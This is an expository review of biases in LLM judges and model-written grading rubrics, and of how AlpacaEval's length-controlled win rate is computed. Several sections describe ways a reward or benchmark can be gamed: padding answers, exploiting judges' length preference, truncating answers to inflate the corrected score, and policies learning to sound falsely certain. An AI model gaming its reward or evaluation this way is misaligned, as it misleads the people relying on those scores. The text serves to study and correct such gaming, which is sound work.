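Sycophancy made an answer more attractive to LLM judges, but emotional language made it less attractive. Lukassen and colleagues took pairs of correct answers to mathematics and science questions, with one answer in each pair clearer and more coherent than the other. GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten the answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. One angry solution to a problem about car prices begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?"

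When the better answer had such a tone, the share of verdicts in its favour fell by 55 to 77 percentage points, depending on the judge. The five judges were 2026 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The drop is the largest effect in the study, but the judges weren't necessarily wrong. The original answer was better mainly because it was clearer, and an outburst in the middle of a calculation makes it less clear. Without human votes on these pairs, we can't say how much of the drop is bias.

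Signs of authority can also count against an answer. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* describes judges as favouring specific-looking details, such as citations and numbers, and warns that they may ignore whether those details are correct. When Lukassen and colleagues added invented citations to answers, only GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the answers that had them. GPT-4o and all five judges from 2026 favoured the answers without them. Some of the citations were absurd, including a quotation attributed to Nelson Mandela about the last step of a bird leaving its nest. The judges may have been right to distrust invented sources, and the test did not include real ones.

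These studies did not vary warmth or how confidently an answer states its claims. Hedging is particularly hard to test by rewriting, because adding "may" changes the claim. A fair test would include both certain and doubtful claims, and check whether the judge prefers the hedge only for the doubtful ones. The results on vagueness are a poor substitute, because a well-hedged answer, unlike a vague one, can state exactly what is uncertain and why.

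### Length or information

Hu and colleagues argue that judges respond to the information in longer answers, not to length itself. In their main experiments, GPT-4 both wrote and judged the answers. One experiment pasted the same answer three times in a row, which tripled its length without adding information. The tripled version won less than half of its comparisons with the single copy. Long answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost clearly. When the researchers asked for more detail without these defects, the detailed answers beat the ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

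The tripled answer shows that extra words alone are not enough to make this judge prefer an answer. But repeating an answer three times is an obvious defect, and a judge that rejects it could still favor answers with subtler padding. The detailed answers were both longer and more informative, so they don't show whether length or information affected the judge's choice.

Soumik tested subtler padding. In 50 pairs, one answer expanded on the other to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts. The score is again the share of pairs the longer answer won minus the share the shorter one won, with ties counting for neither. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer, at −0.12.

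In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut a complete answer down to about 40% of its length, so the longer version contained more information. All five judges preferred the complete answer in at least 88% of these pairs. They could all recognise useful content, but three also preferred longer answers when the extra length added no facts.

If "information" means useful facts, those three judges' verdicts contradict Hu and colleagues' explanation. But Hu and colleagues measure information by how hard the text is to predict, and elaboration might count as information by that measure. Their explanation could then hold, but it would no longer justify the verdicts, because a reader gains nothing from unpredictable filler. They can also attribute almost any long answer's loss to low desirability, the other half of their account. Their experiments show that length alone doesn't decide the verdict, but don't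 rule out that it contributes.

### Judges in 2026

By 2026, several studies had found that judges no longer favoured longer answers as the early ones did, but the studies measured different things. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) examined 21 judges, including models released as late as March 2026. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. On its face, this means the bias has almost vanished.

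The five judges that Soumik tested are all among the 21, so the two measures can be compared directly:

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer when it adds no facts (Soumik) | Correlation between length and verdict (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

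The correlations are close to zero even for judges that clearly preferred padding in the controlled test, so they can't show that a judge is indifferent to padding.

Lukassen and colleagues provide better evidence that judges have changed, because they padded the answers deliberately. When they padded the worse of two answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 16 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance, mostly in favour of the padded answer, while the five judges from 2026 changed between 0 and 3. When they padded the better answer, these five changed between 10 and 19 verdicts per 100, and the padded answer lost support, which reversed the old bias.

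It is harder to say whether this reversal is a bias. The instructions for writing the better answers asked for clear and concise language, so padding removes some of what made them better, and a judge that switches to the other answer may be right. The padding was deliberately redundant, so these judges might still reward extra length that looks more useful, such as additional examples or caveats.

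The same study covered eight typed decision models, which give a probability for each possible verdict without writing any text and on average cost far less than an ordinary LLM judge. Three penalised padding on the better answer, while Clef Flash still favoured it. The probability moved by more than 0.10 in 21% of the cases where padding the better answer left the verdict unchanged. If a training method uses that probability as the reward, padding can change the reward without changing the winner.

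### Telling a judge to ignore length

Lukassen and colleagues told every judge in their tests, "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." GPT-3.5 Turbo still favoured padding, and the newer judges penalised it, so the instruction does not make a judge indifferent to length. It may reduce the effect of length, but we can't tell from these tests by how much, because they never tested a judge without it.

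The results on answer order suggest that how well such instructions work depends heavily on the model. The same prompt told the judges to ignore which answer came first. When the researchers swapped the answers, GPT-4o changed 21 more verdicts per 100 than chance would explain, while the judges from 2026 changed at most 6 more. All the judges got the same wording, so the improvement must have come from the models.

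Changing the judging procedure can reduce some biases more than a warning does. When Soumik asked judges to analyse the answers step by step before giving a verdict, the preference for Markdown fell from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. None of the strategies reduced the preference for longer answers across all the judges.

### From judges to extractors

A model that is biased as a judge isn't necessarily biased when it writes criteria, because the difference it writes down need not be the one that would have swayed its verdict. A model that favours long answers might still write a precise criterion about a missing warning. Another might judge every pair correctly and still list headings among the differences because the prompt asked for differences. If Chen and colleagues are right that a model which sees both answers writes criteria to defend a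 preference it already has, a judge's bias would carry over to its criteria, but tests of verdicts can't confirm this.

The direction of the bias could also change when a model writes criteria instead of judging answers. A model that penalises padding as a judge might write criteria that require concise answers, or it might ask for "a thorough explanation" because thoroughness seems desirable in a rubric. None of the studies described here tested o3-mini, the extractor in OnlineRubrics, as a judge, so even its preferences in that role remain unknown.

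When one answer is much better in substance, style usually doesn't decide a judge's verdict. After an edit, the typed decision models changed 30% of their least confident verdicts but only 3% of their most confident ones. These figures exclude the tests in which the better answer had an emotional tone or a citation, where the models changed even confident verdicts. Extractors lack this protection, because they can write a criterion about headings even when one answer is plainly better, as in the kettle example.

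## What extractors actually write: audits of generated criteria

Finding out how often extractors turn style into criteria requires reading the criteria they write and counting. Rezaei and colleagues published a rough count for OnlineRubrics. Other researchers have examined criteria that language models write in related tasks, such as explaining people's choices between two answers or drafting a rubric from the prompt alone.

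### The criteria in OnlineRubrics

Rezaei and colleagues had a language model compare the rubrics from the start of training with those from the last pass through the prompts, and grouped the changes by theme. Practicality accounts for 8.33% of the samples, "holistic evaluation and anti-gaming" for 7.69%, structure and organisation for 6.58%, and handling of uncertainty and errors for 5.04%. Most of the other common themes concern reasoning and evidence.

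By these labels, structure is a minor theme, slightly less common than criteria against gaming the rubric. The labels don't show whether a criterion was warranted for its prompt. A criterion requiring ordered steps in a laboratory procedure and one requiring subheadings in the answer to a yes-or-no question would both count as structure, though only the first is warranted. Unwarranted demands for length can also fall under other labels. For example, a criterion requiring evidence from several methods counts as "evidence synthesis" even if the user wanted one sentence. The 6.58% is therefore neither an estimate of nor an upper limit on the share of unwarranted style criteria, and it doesn't account for how much each criterion weighs.

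In one published example, a request for an economical chemical synthesis, the human expert's rubric rewards bold section titles. With the original model as the control, the language model extractor added thirteen criteria worth 43 points, compared with 51 positive points in the human rubric. None of the thirteen mentions headings, bullet points or bold type, and one gives 3 points to an answer that is "concise and focused" and contains only the necessary steps and hazards.

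The extracted criteria still favour longer answers. Eight of them, worth 25 points, reward material such as yields and temperatures, reaction monitoring, purification, an alternative route and an economic analysis. Some of this follows from the request, but answers also earn 2 points for explaining how to scale the synthesis up beyond the laboratory bench, which the user didn't ask about. Although these criteria concern content rather than style, a policy that tries to meet them all will write a long answer, and the 3 points for concision do little to offset this.

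For a question about how a protein called NRF1 protects neurons, the extractor did write a formatting criterion. It gives 5 points for clear organisation "using well-defined sections, subheadings, or bullet points", and another criterion gives 5 points for a concise list of only the relevant mechanisms. Together they make up 10 of the 21 extracted points. The formatting criterion also requires the answer to link each mechanism to its effect on the neurons. Because the grader gives no partial credit, an answer that explains every link in good prose could score zero on that criterion. Subheadings may well help if the answer has to cover many mechanisms, so even someone who reads the whole criterion has to judge whether the question warrants the formatting.

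### Criteria for judging code

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) derived criteria from both a language model and people for three kinds of coding help: autocompletion, edits to existing code, and chat. For each kind, GPT-4o read ninety pairs of answers in small batches and listed how the answers differed. Three engineers reviewed thirty pairs and explained their preferences in writing, and a language model turned the explanations into criteria. Merging the two lists left ten criteria for each kind of help.

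These lists can't show how often a model writes criteria about style by default, because the prompt told GPT-4o to look beyond surface traits and avoid generic qualities such as clarity, conciseness and formality. All three final lists still include criteria on clarity and conciseness, perhaps because the engineers had mentioned those qualities.

Mittal and colleagues then estimated how strongly each criterion predicted the choices of developers and of thirteen automated judges. In chat, the judges gave more weight than developers did to detailed explanations of the code, and less to solutions that fit the domain. The judges had instructions to ignore length, and the researchers had removed requests that were mainly for an explanation. The judges therefore probably favored more explanation than many users wanted, although the criterion combines clarity with detail and so doesn't isolate length.

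In autocompletion and edits, the judges tended to give explicit, readable code, such as a variable named "user_count" instead of "uc", less weight than developers did. A general preference for presentation can't explain both results.

One of the thirteen judges was o3-mini, the extractor in OnlineRubrics. In chat, its regression weight on code explanation was 0.33 higher than the developers', and its weight on domain-specific detail was 0.74 lower. An extractor with the same preferences might write criteria that reward fuller explanations where users want a solution that fits their problem. But the study compared individual judges with the developers 390 times, and 35 of those comparisons showed a significant gap at the 95% level, where about 20 would by chance. The code explanation result is more reliable than the one on domain-specific detail, because three other judges also gave code explanation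 significantly more weight than developers did and the pooled result is in the same direction.

### Criteria recovered from people's choices

In OnlineRubrics, the extractor itself determines which features make an answer better. Other methods are designed to infer why people preferred one answer in a pair over the other.

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) ask a language model to propose principles that would explain each choice people made between two answers, such as "select the more polite output". They merge similar principles, have a model apply each one to the pairs of answers, and keep those that best predict people's choices. To look for biases, they generated 400 principles, picked out the suspicious ones by hand, and tested them on about 13,000 choices from three datasets. For two of these principles, the table shows how often each applied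 to a pair and, when it did, how often it matched people's choice.

| Dataset | "Overly lengthy" answer: applied | Matched people's choice | Numbered list: applied | Matched people's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 80.4% | 52.2% | 12.2% | 73.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 97.1% | 57.1% | 45.5% | 62.3% |
| PRISM | 96.9% | 57.7% | 17.7% | 71.6% |

The method ranks principles by the number of correct predictions minus the number of wrong ones. This favours length, which is a weak guide to people's choices but applies to nearly every pair. On PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics, choosing the overly long answer yields about 15 more correct predictions than wrong ones per 100 pairs. Choosing the numbered list yields only about 8 more, although it is right more often when it applies. By default the method also drops any principle that applies to fewer than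 10% of pairs, so it could discard a perfectly reliable principle about missing drug warnings. Selecting criteria for how well they explain a whole dataset therefore favours features that apply to many pairs.

Some of the resulting lists for AlpacaEval included a preference for verbose or redundant answers. Findeis and colleagues doubt that the people who made the choices consciously followed such a rule, and stress that their method finds correlations, not causes. Since they selected the suspicious principles by hand, the results don't show what share of all principles concerned style.

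Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) separate formatting and tone from length in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. They represent each answer as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, then train a small network to break the difference between two answers into 32 features, about four of which are active for any pair. A language model names each feature from examples. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when the difference in word count stays the same.

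In data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), Markdown formatting raised the predicted win rate by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48 points. People's preference for formatting is therefore not just a preference for length, although formatted answers could still differ in content. The effect of tone depended on the setting. Informal language raised the predicted win rate by 7 points on Reddit, but a dislike of informal language was the largest effect on PRISM in a comparison of features across datasets.

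Although Community Alignment annotators strongly preferred lists on average, Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. A criterion that rewards bullet points on every prompt would be wrong for those annotators.

### When an accurate description makes a bad reward

Community Alignment also shows how a criterion can describe people's choices correctly and still fail as a reward. Answers that emphasised sustainability had a predicted win rate 34 points lower. The annotators were probably not hostile to environmental concerns, since 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability wasn't relevant to the questions. The criterion "does not emphasise sustainability" would predict the annotators' choices well, but as a reward it would penalise a good answer to someone who asks how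 to reduce a household's emissions.

Penalizing hedging carries the same risk. In HH-RLHF, an early dataset of human preferences between answers, judged for helpfulness and harmlessness, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered the predicted win rate by 14 points. People may have been rejecting evasive responses to questions that had clear answers. A policy rewarded for not expressing uncertainty could learn to sound certain even when the evidence is weak.

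The description leaves out the conditions under which people made their choices, so a reward based on it also applies to prompts where those conditions don't hold. The reward also turns a tendency into a rule. On PRISM, "people choose the overly long answer" is wrong for 42% of the pairs it applies to, but a rubric that rewards length would favor the longer answer in those pairs too. More data would measure the tendency more precisely but wouldn't fix this problem, because the description was already accurate.

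Written principles have an advantage over a reward model that has absorbed the same bias. As Findeis and colleagues point out, people can read the principles and remove the bad ones before using them. OnlineRubrics makes this harder because it writes new criteria for every prompt during training.

### Comparisons with human rubrics

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting unwarranted criteria. It compares human-written and model-generated criteria, using ratings of how necessary each criterion was to the request and how rigidly it constrained the answer.

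| | Human-written | Model-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Number of criteria | 574 | 732 |
| Lowest rating for necessity | 10.1% | 17.9% |
| Rigid but of little necessity | 8.4% | 13.7% |

The models wrote unnecessary criteria more often than people did, but most of their criteria were above the lowest category, and the average necessity was almost the same, 3.68 against 3.83. The models saw only the instruction, so they couldn't copy a heading from an answer.

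Unnecessary criteria aren't always about style. In one example, a user asks for Java code that converts every possible SQL query into the format of MongoDB, another database. The human rubric requires the answer to admit that covering all cases is unrealistic. The generated rubric requires a particular software library and code structure, and leads the judge to prefer an answer that falsely claims to handle everything. Zhang and colleagues describe this as putting style before feasibility, but the faulty criteria are about programming choices, not length, formatting or tone. Rating OnlineRubrics' criteria in the same way, and counting style and substance separately, would give the figure that its theme labels can't provide.

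They also report that between 54% and 76% of generated criteria, depending on the method, matched nothing in the human rubric. These rates partly reflect list length. Most human rubrics had four to six criteria, while some methods generated about fifteen. If each human criterion matched only one generated criterion, a list of fifteen that covered all five criteria in a human rubric would still leave two thirds unmatched. List length explains less of RocketEval's result. Its lists averaged only 4.4 criteria, yet 54% matched nothing, and it recovered just 35% of the human criteria. *RubricRAG* (2026) uses a similar measure with an explicit similarity threshold, so its count of unmatched criteria also depends on that threshold.

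The missing criteria had a large effect on verdicts. GPT-5.1 agreed with people's choices on 51.5% of the pairs without a rubric, 54.6% with rubrics it wrote itself, and 82.9% with human ones. Zhang and colleagues had deliberately collected difficult pairs. In many, the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone, and writing criteria first helped the judge little with these. But other pairs were difficult because of complex instructions or faulty reasoning, so the 28-point gap doesn't measure the effect of style alone.

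Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, found a similar gap between generated and expert rubrics when they used both to rank answers from eight models. For the best method, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.43, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation doesn't show what the rubrics disagreed about, and expert rubrics also have faults. They left out one benchmark's chemistry questions partly because the experts' criteria were vague or hedged. They also found that the expert-written answers in HealthBench didn't score highly on its physician-written rubrics. The experts may have written more briefly than the rubrics reward, but the study didn't test this.

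Criteria also vary with the model that writes them. GER-Eval, a study cited by Chen and colleagues, found that generated rubrics were consistent within one model but differed markedly between models. A count of the criteria that o3-mini wrote for OnlineRubrics may therefore be a poor guide to what another extractor would write, even with the same instructions.

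## How a length-controlled win rate is calculated

Researchers usually report a trained policy's progress as a win rate, whatever criteria the extractor writes, and a judge's length bias can inflate that rate. The best-known correction is the length-controlled (LC) win rate, which Dubois and colleagues described in April 2024. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) still treats it as the primary measure, and *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists it as one of AlpacaEval's three official metrics.

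### Instructions, baseline and judge

AlpacaEval's 805 instructions come from several older datasets. Its developers chose them to resemble what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from Stanford. The baseline's answers are stored in advance. According to the documentation on PyPI's *alpaca eval* page, the judge (also GPT-4 Turbo) writes a single token to name the better answer. The software randomises which answer comes first and reads how much probability the judge gave to each option.

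The developers knew early on that judges favoured long answers, but people seemed to favour them too. According to the copy of the 2023 documentation on Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval* page, when two answers differed by more than 30 characters, the GPT-4 judge chose the longer one 68% of the time and people did so 64% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the majority of annotators on 62.2% of pairs, almost as often as a single annotator did (65.7%). The developers therefore did not correct for length at first. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, model builders had a reason to exploit the judge's preferences, and the developers made the length-controlled (LC) win rate the default in March 2024.

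### The causal question

The LC win rate uses verdicts the judge has already given to estimate what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's. Nobody can observe this directly, and rewriting the answers to equal length tends to change their content too, as the controlled tests of judges showed.

Dubois and colleagues treat the effect that passes through length as unwanted. The remaining direct effect includes everything else about the answers, such as their accuracy and relevance, but also their formatting and tone. Statisticians call length a mediator, a variable through which a cause has part of its effect. The controlled direct effect is the effect that remains when the mediator is held at a chosen value, which for the LC win rate is a length difference of zero.

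### The regression

The calculation has two steps. The first fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the length difference and the instruction. For a tested model *m*, a baseline *b* and an instruction *x*, the predicted probability that the judge prefers *m*'s answer is

P = logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d ÷ s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ]

Here *d* is the length of *m*'s answer minus the length of the baseline's, and *s* is the standard deviation of these differences. The logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−t)), turns any number *t* into a probability. It gives 50% for zero, more than 50% for positive numbers and less than 50% for negative numbers.

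The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the tested model's general advantage or disadvantage against the baseline.

The length term first divides the length difference by its standard deviation. The formula doesn't subtract the average difference, so two answers of equal length give zero. The tanh function then compresses large differences, turning 0.5 into 0.46, 1 into 0.76, 2 into 0.96 and 3 into 0.995, and never exceeds 1. Dubois and colleagues chose it because they expected extra length to have strongly diminishing returns. The coefficient φ measures how closely the verdicts on this model follow length. A positive φ means the model does better on the instructions where it writes more.

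The instruction term accounts for the baseline being better at some tasks than others. Each instruction has a number γ_x for how difficult it is for the baseline, and each model has a coefficient ψ_m for how strongly its results depend on that difficulty. If the baseline is weak at a coding task, most models will do better against it there. The term makes the other estimates more precise by explaining variation that would otherwise look like noise. It isn't needed to separate a model's direct effect from its effect through length, because the choice of model doesn't cause an instruction's difficulty.

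The second step sets the length term to zero for every instruction and averages the predictions that remain:

LC win rate = 100 × average over *x* of logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ]

### A worked example

Suppose that for one instruction the model and instruction terms add up to −0.4, the length coefficient is 0.9, and the tested model's answer is longer than the baseline's by one standard deviation. Since tanh(1) is 0.762, the length term is 0.9 × 0.762, or 0.685. The sum is 0.285, which the logistic function converts to a 57.1% predicted preference for the tested model. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4, which gives 40.1%. The regression attributes the 17-point difference to length.

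The next table shows what the same regression would predict if the answer had a different length.

| Length difference, in standard deviations | Length term | Predicted preference | With the length term set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.685 | 25.2% | 40.1% |
| 0 | 0 | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| +1 | +0.685 | 57.1% | 40.1% |
| +2 | +0.868 | 61.5% | 40.1% |
| +3 | +0.896 | 62.1% | 40.1% |

The first standard deviation of extra length is worth 17 points, and the third is worth less than one.

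The LC win rate is the average of these predictions over all the instructions. If there were only three instructions, and their model and instruction terms added up to −1.4, −0.4 and 0.6, the predictions would be 19.8%, 40.1% and 64.6%, and the LC win rate would be 41.5%.

The judge's verdicts affect this average only by determining the coefficients. If the judge had given the answer in the example a probability of 0.9, the LC win rate would still count it as 0.401 with the same coefficients.

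LC win rates come with smaller standard errors than raw ones, probably because a regression's predictions vary less from one instruction to the next than real verdicts do. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) reports a raw win rate of 42.3% with a standard error of 1.46 points for one model, and an LC win rate of 41.9% with a standard error of 0.77. Both figures come from the same 805 instructions, whereas reducing the error that much with more data would take between three and four times as many. If the standard error reflects only the variation between predictions, it omits the uncertainty in the regression's coefficients, and a lead of two LC points is less certain than the standard error suggests.

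### Why a model scores 50% against itself

Dubois and colleagues designed the regression so that, as with raw win rates, a baseline's length-controlled win rate against itself is 50%, and two models' win rates against each other add up to 100%.

When a model is compared with itself, θ_m equals θ_b and ψ_m equals ψ_b, so the model and instruction terms are zero. The length term is also zero because the answers are equally long. The sum is therefore 0 for every instruction, and the logistic function converts this to a win rate of 50%.

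If φ is the same for a pair of models in either order, their LC predictions against each other add up to 100%. Swapping the models reverses the signs of θ_m − θ_b, ψ_m − ψ_b and the length difference. The length term also changes sign, because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t). The whole sum therefore changes sign, and logistic(−t) = 1 − logistic(t). In the worked example, the tested model's LC prediction is logistic(−0.4), or 40.1%, and the baseline's is logistic(0.4), or 59.9%.

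Adding another term to the regression preserves these properties if the term is zero for identical answers and changes sign when the answers swap places. The regression can therefore also include differences in formatting. LMSYS (2024), the organisation behind the voting site Chatbot Arena, later added style coefficients to its ratings in a similar way.

The formula can also predict the result between two models that the judge never compared. If model A's terms against the baseline add up to −0.4 on some instruction and model B's add up to −1.0, A's advantage over B is 0.6, and the predicted preference for A is 64.6%. Dubois and colleagues use this to recalculate the whole leaderboard for any choice of baseline. Because the prediction assumes that advantages add up, the formula can't represent a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A on a single instruction.

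### Fitting the coefficients

The software finds the coefficients that minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the judge's. Because every comparison on the leaderboard involves the same baseline, the tested models' coefficients can absorb θ_b and ψ_b. That leaves three coefficients for each model (θ, φ and ψ) and one difficulty for each instruction. With 128 models, that is 1,189 numbers to estimate from 103,040 comparisons.

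Dubois and colleagues first fit one regression to all the models at once, with ψ_m − ψ_b fixed at 1, and keep only the instruction difficulties from it. They then hold these difficulties fixed and fit the three remaining coefficients separately for each model. To guard against overfitting, they use five-fold cross-validation and L2 regularisation, which penalises large coefficients.

Because the models are fitted separately, adding a new one does not change earlier scores, which matters for a public leaderboard. The instruction difficulties also stay fixed at the developers' original estimates. Re-estimating them with every new model would make them more accurate, but Dubois and colleagues decided that this did not justify constantly changing the leaderboard.

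### Why the length coefficient carries a penalty

The length coefficient φ has an additional penalty, because without it someone could exploit the correction. Suppose a cheater keeps the few model answers that are much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cuts all the others down to a few characters. The short answers lose and the full-length ones win. In a regression fitted to these verdicts, length explains almost everything, so φ becomes very large. When the second step sets the length difference to zero, the formula predicts wins even for the truncated answers.

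Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers. The raw win rate of the truncated set was 3.7%, or about 30 clear wins in 805 comparisons. The LC win rate was 25.9% without the penalty, seven times the raw rate, and 12.2% with it. Because the penalty discourages a large φ, the regression attributes the losses first to a low θ, meaning a weak model, and uses length only for what is left over.

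The penalty only partly fixes the problem, since 12.2% is still more than three times the raw figure. Truncating answers wouldn't have raised GPT-4's score, however. The three non-Turbo versions of GPT-4 on the leaderboard had LC win rates between 30.2% and 38.1% with their full answers, which is more than the truncated answers scored even without the penalty.

In principle, the penalty could also affect a model that wasn't set up to game the metric but nearly always writes much more than the baseline. For such a model, tanh(d ÷ s) is close to 1 on almost every instruction, so it is hard to tell from the data whether the model wins because its answers are better or because they are longer. A penalty on φ pushes the regression towards the first explanation, which would make the correction too small. Dubois and colleagues kept the penalty weak and report that it had no noticeable effect on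 models that weren't set up to game the metric.

### Asking the same model for shorter or longer answers

To test whether the correction works, Dubois and colleagues varied only how much six models wrote. For the verbose version, they prompted the model to "Answer with as much detail as possible", and for the concise version, to be as concise as it could while still including all the necessary information. The table gives the win rates in percent for the concise, standard and verbose versions.

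| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: LC | Standard: raw | Standard: LC | Verbose: raw | Verbose: LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
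| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

One sentence in the prompt could move GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled (LC) win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Dubois and colleagues measure this sensitivity as "gameability", the standard deviation of a model's win rate across the three prompts as a share of that win rate. Average gameability fell from about a quarter for raw win rates to a tenth for LC win rates.

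The improvement was uneven. For Mixtral, the gap between the concise and verbose versions almost disappeared, from 10.9 points to 0.2. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4 it shrank only from 13.8 points to 12.2, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it grew from 5.4 to 6.2. Measuring the gap in points makes the correction look worse than it is, because a raw win rate near 10% has little room to fall. On the scale that the regression uses, before the logistic function, GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap shrank by about a third, which is still a much smaller reduction than Mixtral's.

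Some of the remaining gap may be deserved. A model that answers as briefly as possible will sometimes leave out something the user needed, and it should then score lower. The test can't separate this loss from leftover length bias, because nobody checked whether the concise answers were as complete as the verbose ones.

### Agreement with human votes

A measure could be insensitive to length and still be a poor guide to quality, so Dubois and colleagues also compared AlpacaEval's ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, which rates models using votes from people who put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 for raw win rates to 0.98 for LC win rates. If no models tie, a model's places in the two rankings typically differ by 3.8 (as a root mean square) at a correlation of 0.94, and by 2.2 at 0.98.

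The bootstrap p-value for this improvement is 0.07, so it is not quite significant at the usual 5% level. Thirty-eight models are not many for distinguishing two such high correlations. Dubois and colleagues also call Chatbot Arena only a "silver standard", since its voters may pay more attention to surface features than to qualities that are harder to check, such as factual accuracy. If voters favour long answers too, agreement with them doesn't show that a measure is free of length bias.

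The correction changed the leaderboard considerably. These are some of the results from March 2024:

| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
| Snorkel's version of Mistral, best of 16 answers | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |
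| Guanaco 13B | 1,774 | 3.5% | 3.0% | down 12 |

Snorkel's small open model ranked above Claude 3 Opus before the correction but was ten points behind it afterwards. Proprietary models, which often wrote shorter answers, generally gained, while open models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback fell furthest in the rankings. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with the idea that developers of open models had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers, though it doesn't prove that anyone did so on purpose.

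The correction doesn't depend on average length alone. Guanaco's answers were shorter than the baseline's on average, but the correction still lowered its win rate slightly. The regression uses the length difference on each instruction and a coefficient fitted to each model, so nobody can calculate the LC win rate from just a raw win rate and an average length.

*RainbowPO* includes a comparison of training methods in which the LC win rate showed a difference that the raw win rate barely registered. Zhao and colleagues started with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, and changed its formula to adjust for the length of each answer. The raw win rate went from 42.3% to 42.4%, while the average answer became about 10% shorter and the LC win rate rose from 41.9% to 44.3%.

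### Two simpler corrections

Other people had already proposed simpler ways to correct for length, and Dubois and colleagues tested two of them.

The length-balanced win rate divides the instructions into those where the tested model wrote more than the baseline and those where it wrote less, and gives both groups equal weight. Suppose a model wrote more on 700 instructions and won 60% of them, and wrote less on 105 and won 30%. Its raw win rate is 56.1%, but its length-balanced win rate is the average of 60% and 30%, or 45%. The 105 short answers count as much as the 700 long ones, so a few unusual verdicts among them can noticeably change the result. The metric is also easy to cheat by truncating most answers. If the few answers left intact are slightly longer than the baseline's and win, they make up half the score, however many truncated answers lose.

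The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference. Dubois and colleagues tried several functions and got the best results with a logistic one. The drawback is that the two models' normalised rates may not add up to 100%, as win rates should. If the function were simply the ratio of the two lengths, a model that wins 60% with answers 1.2 times as long as the baseline's would get 60 ÷ 1.2, or 50%, while the baseline would get 40 × 1.2, or 48%.

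| Measure | Gameability (lower is better) | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Points gained by truncation (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 26% | 0.94 | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 0.98 | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 15% | 0.96 | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 0.95 | 40.8 |

The last column gives the truncated GPT-4 answers' score on each measure minus their raw win rate of 3.7%. The length-balanced win rate does worse than the length-controlled one on all three tests. Length normalisation resists truncation better than length control and needs no regression. Dubois and colleagues still preferred length control because it did better on the other two tests, readers can interpret it as a win rate, and it estimates a defined causal quantity.

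### Using another judge or baseline

An LC win rate depends on the judge and the baseline. Against the GPT-4 Turbo baseline, Mistral Large scored 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus, and 45.5% when it judged its own answers. Although the scores varied, all three judges ranked the five models in this test in the same order.

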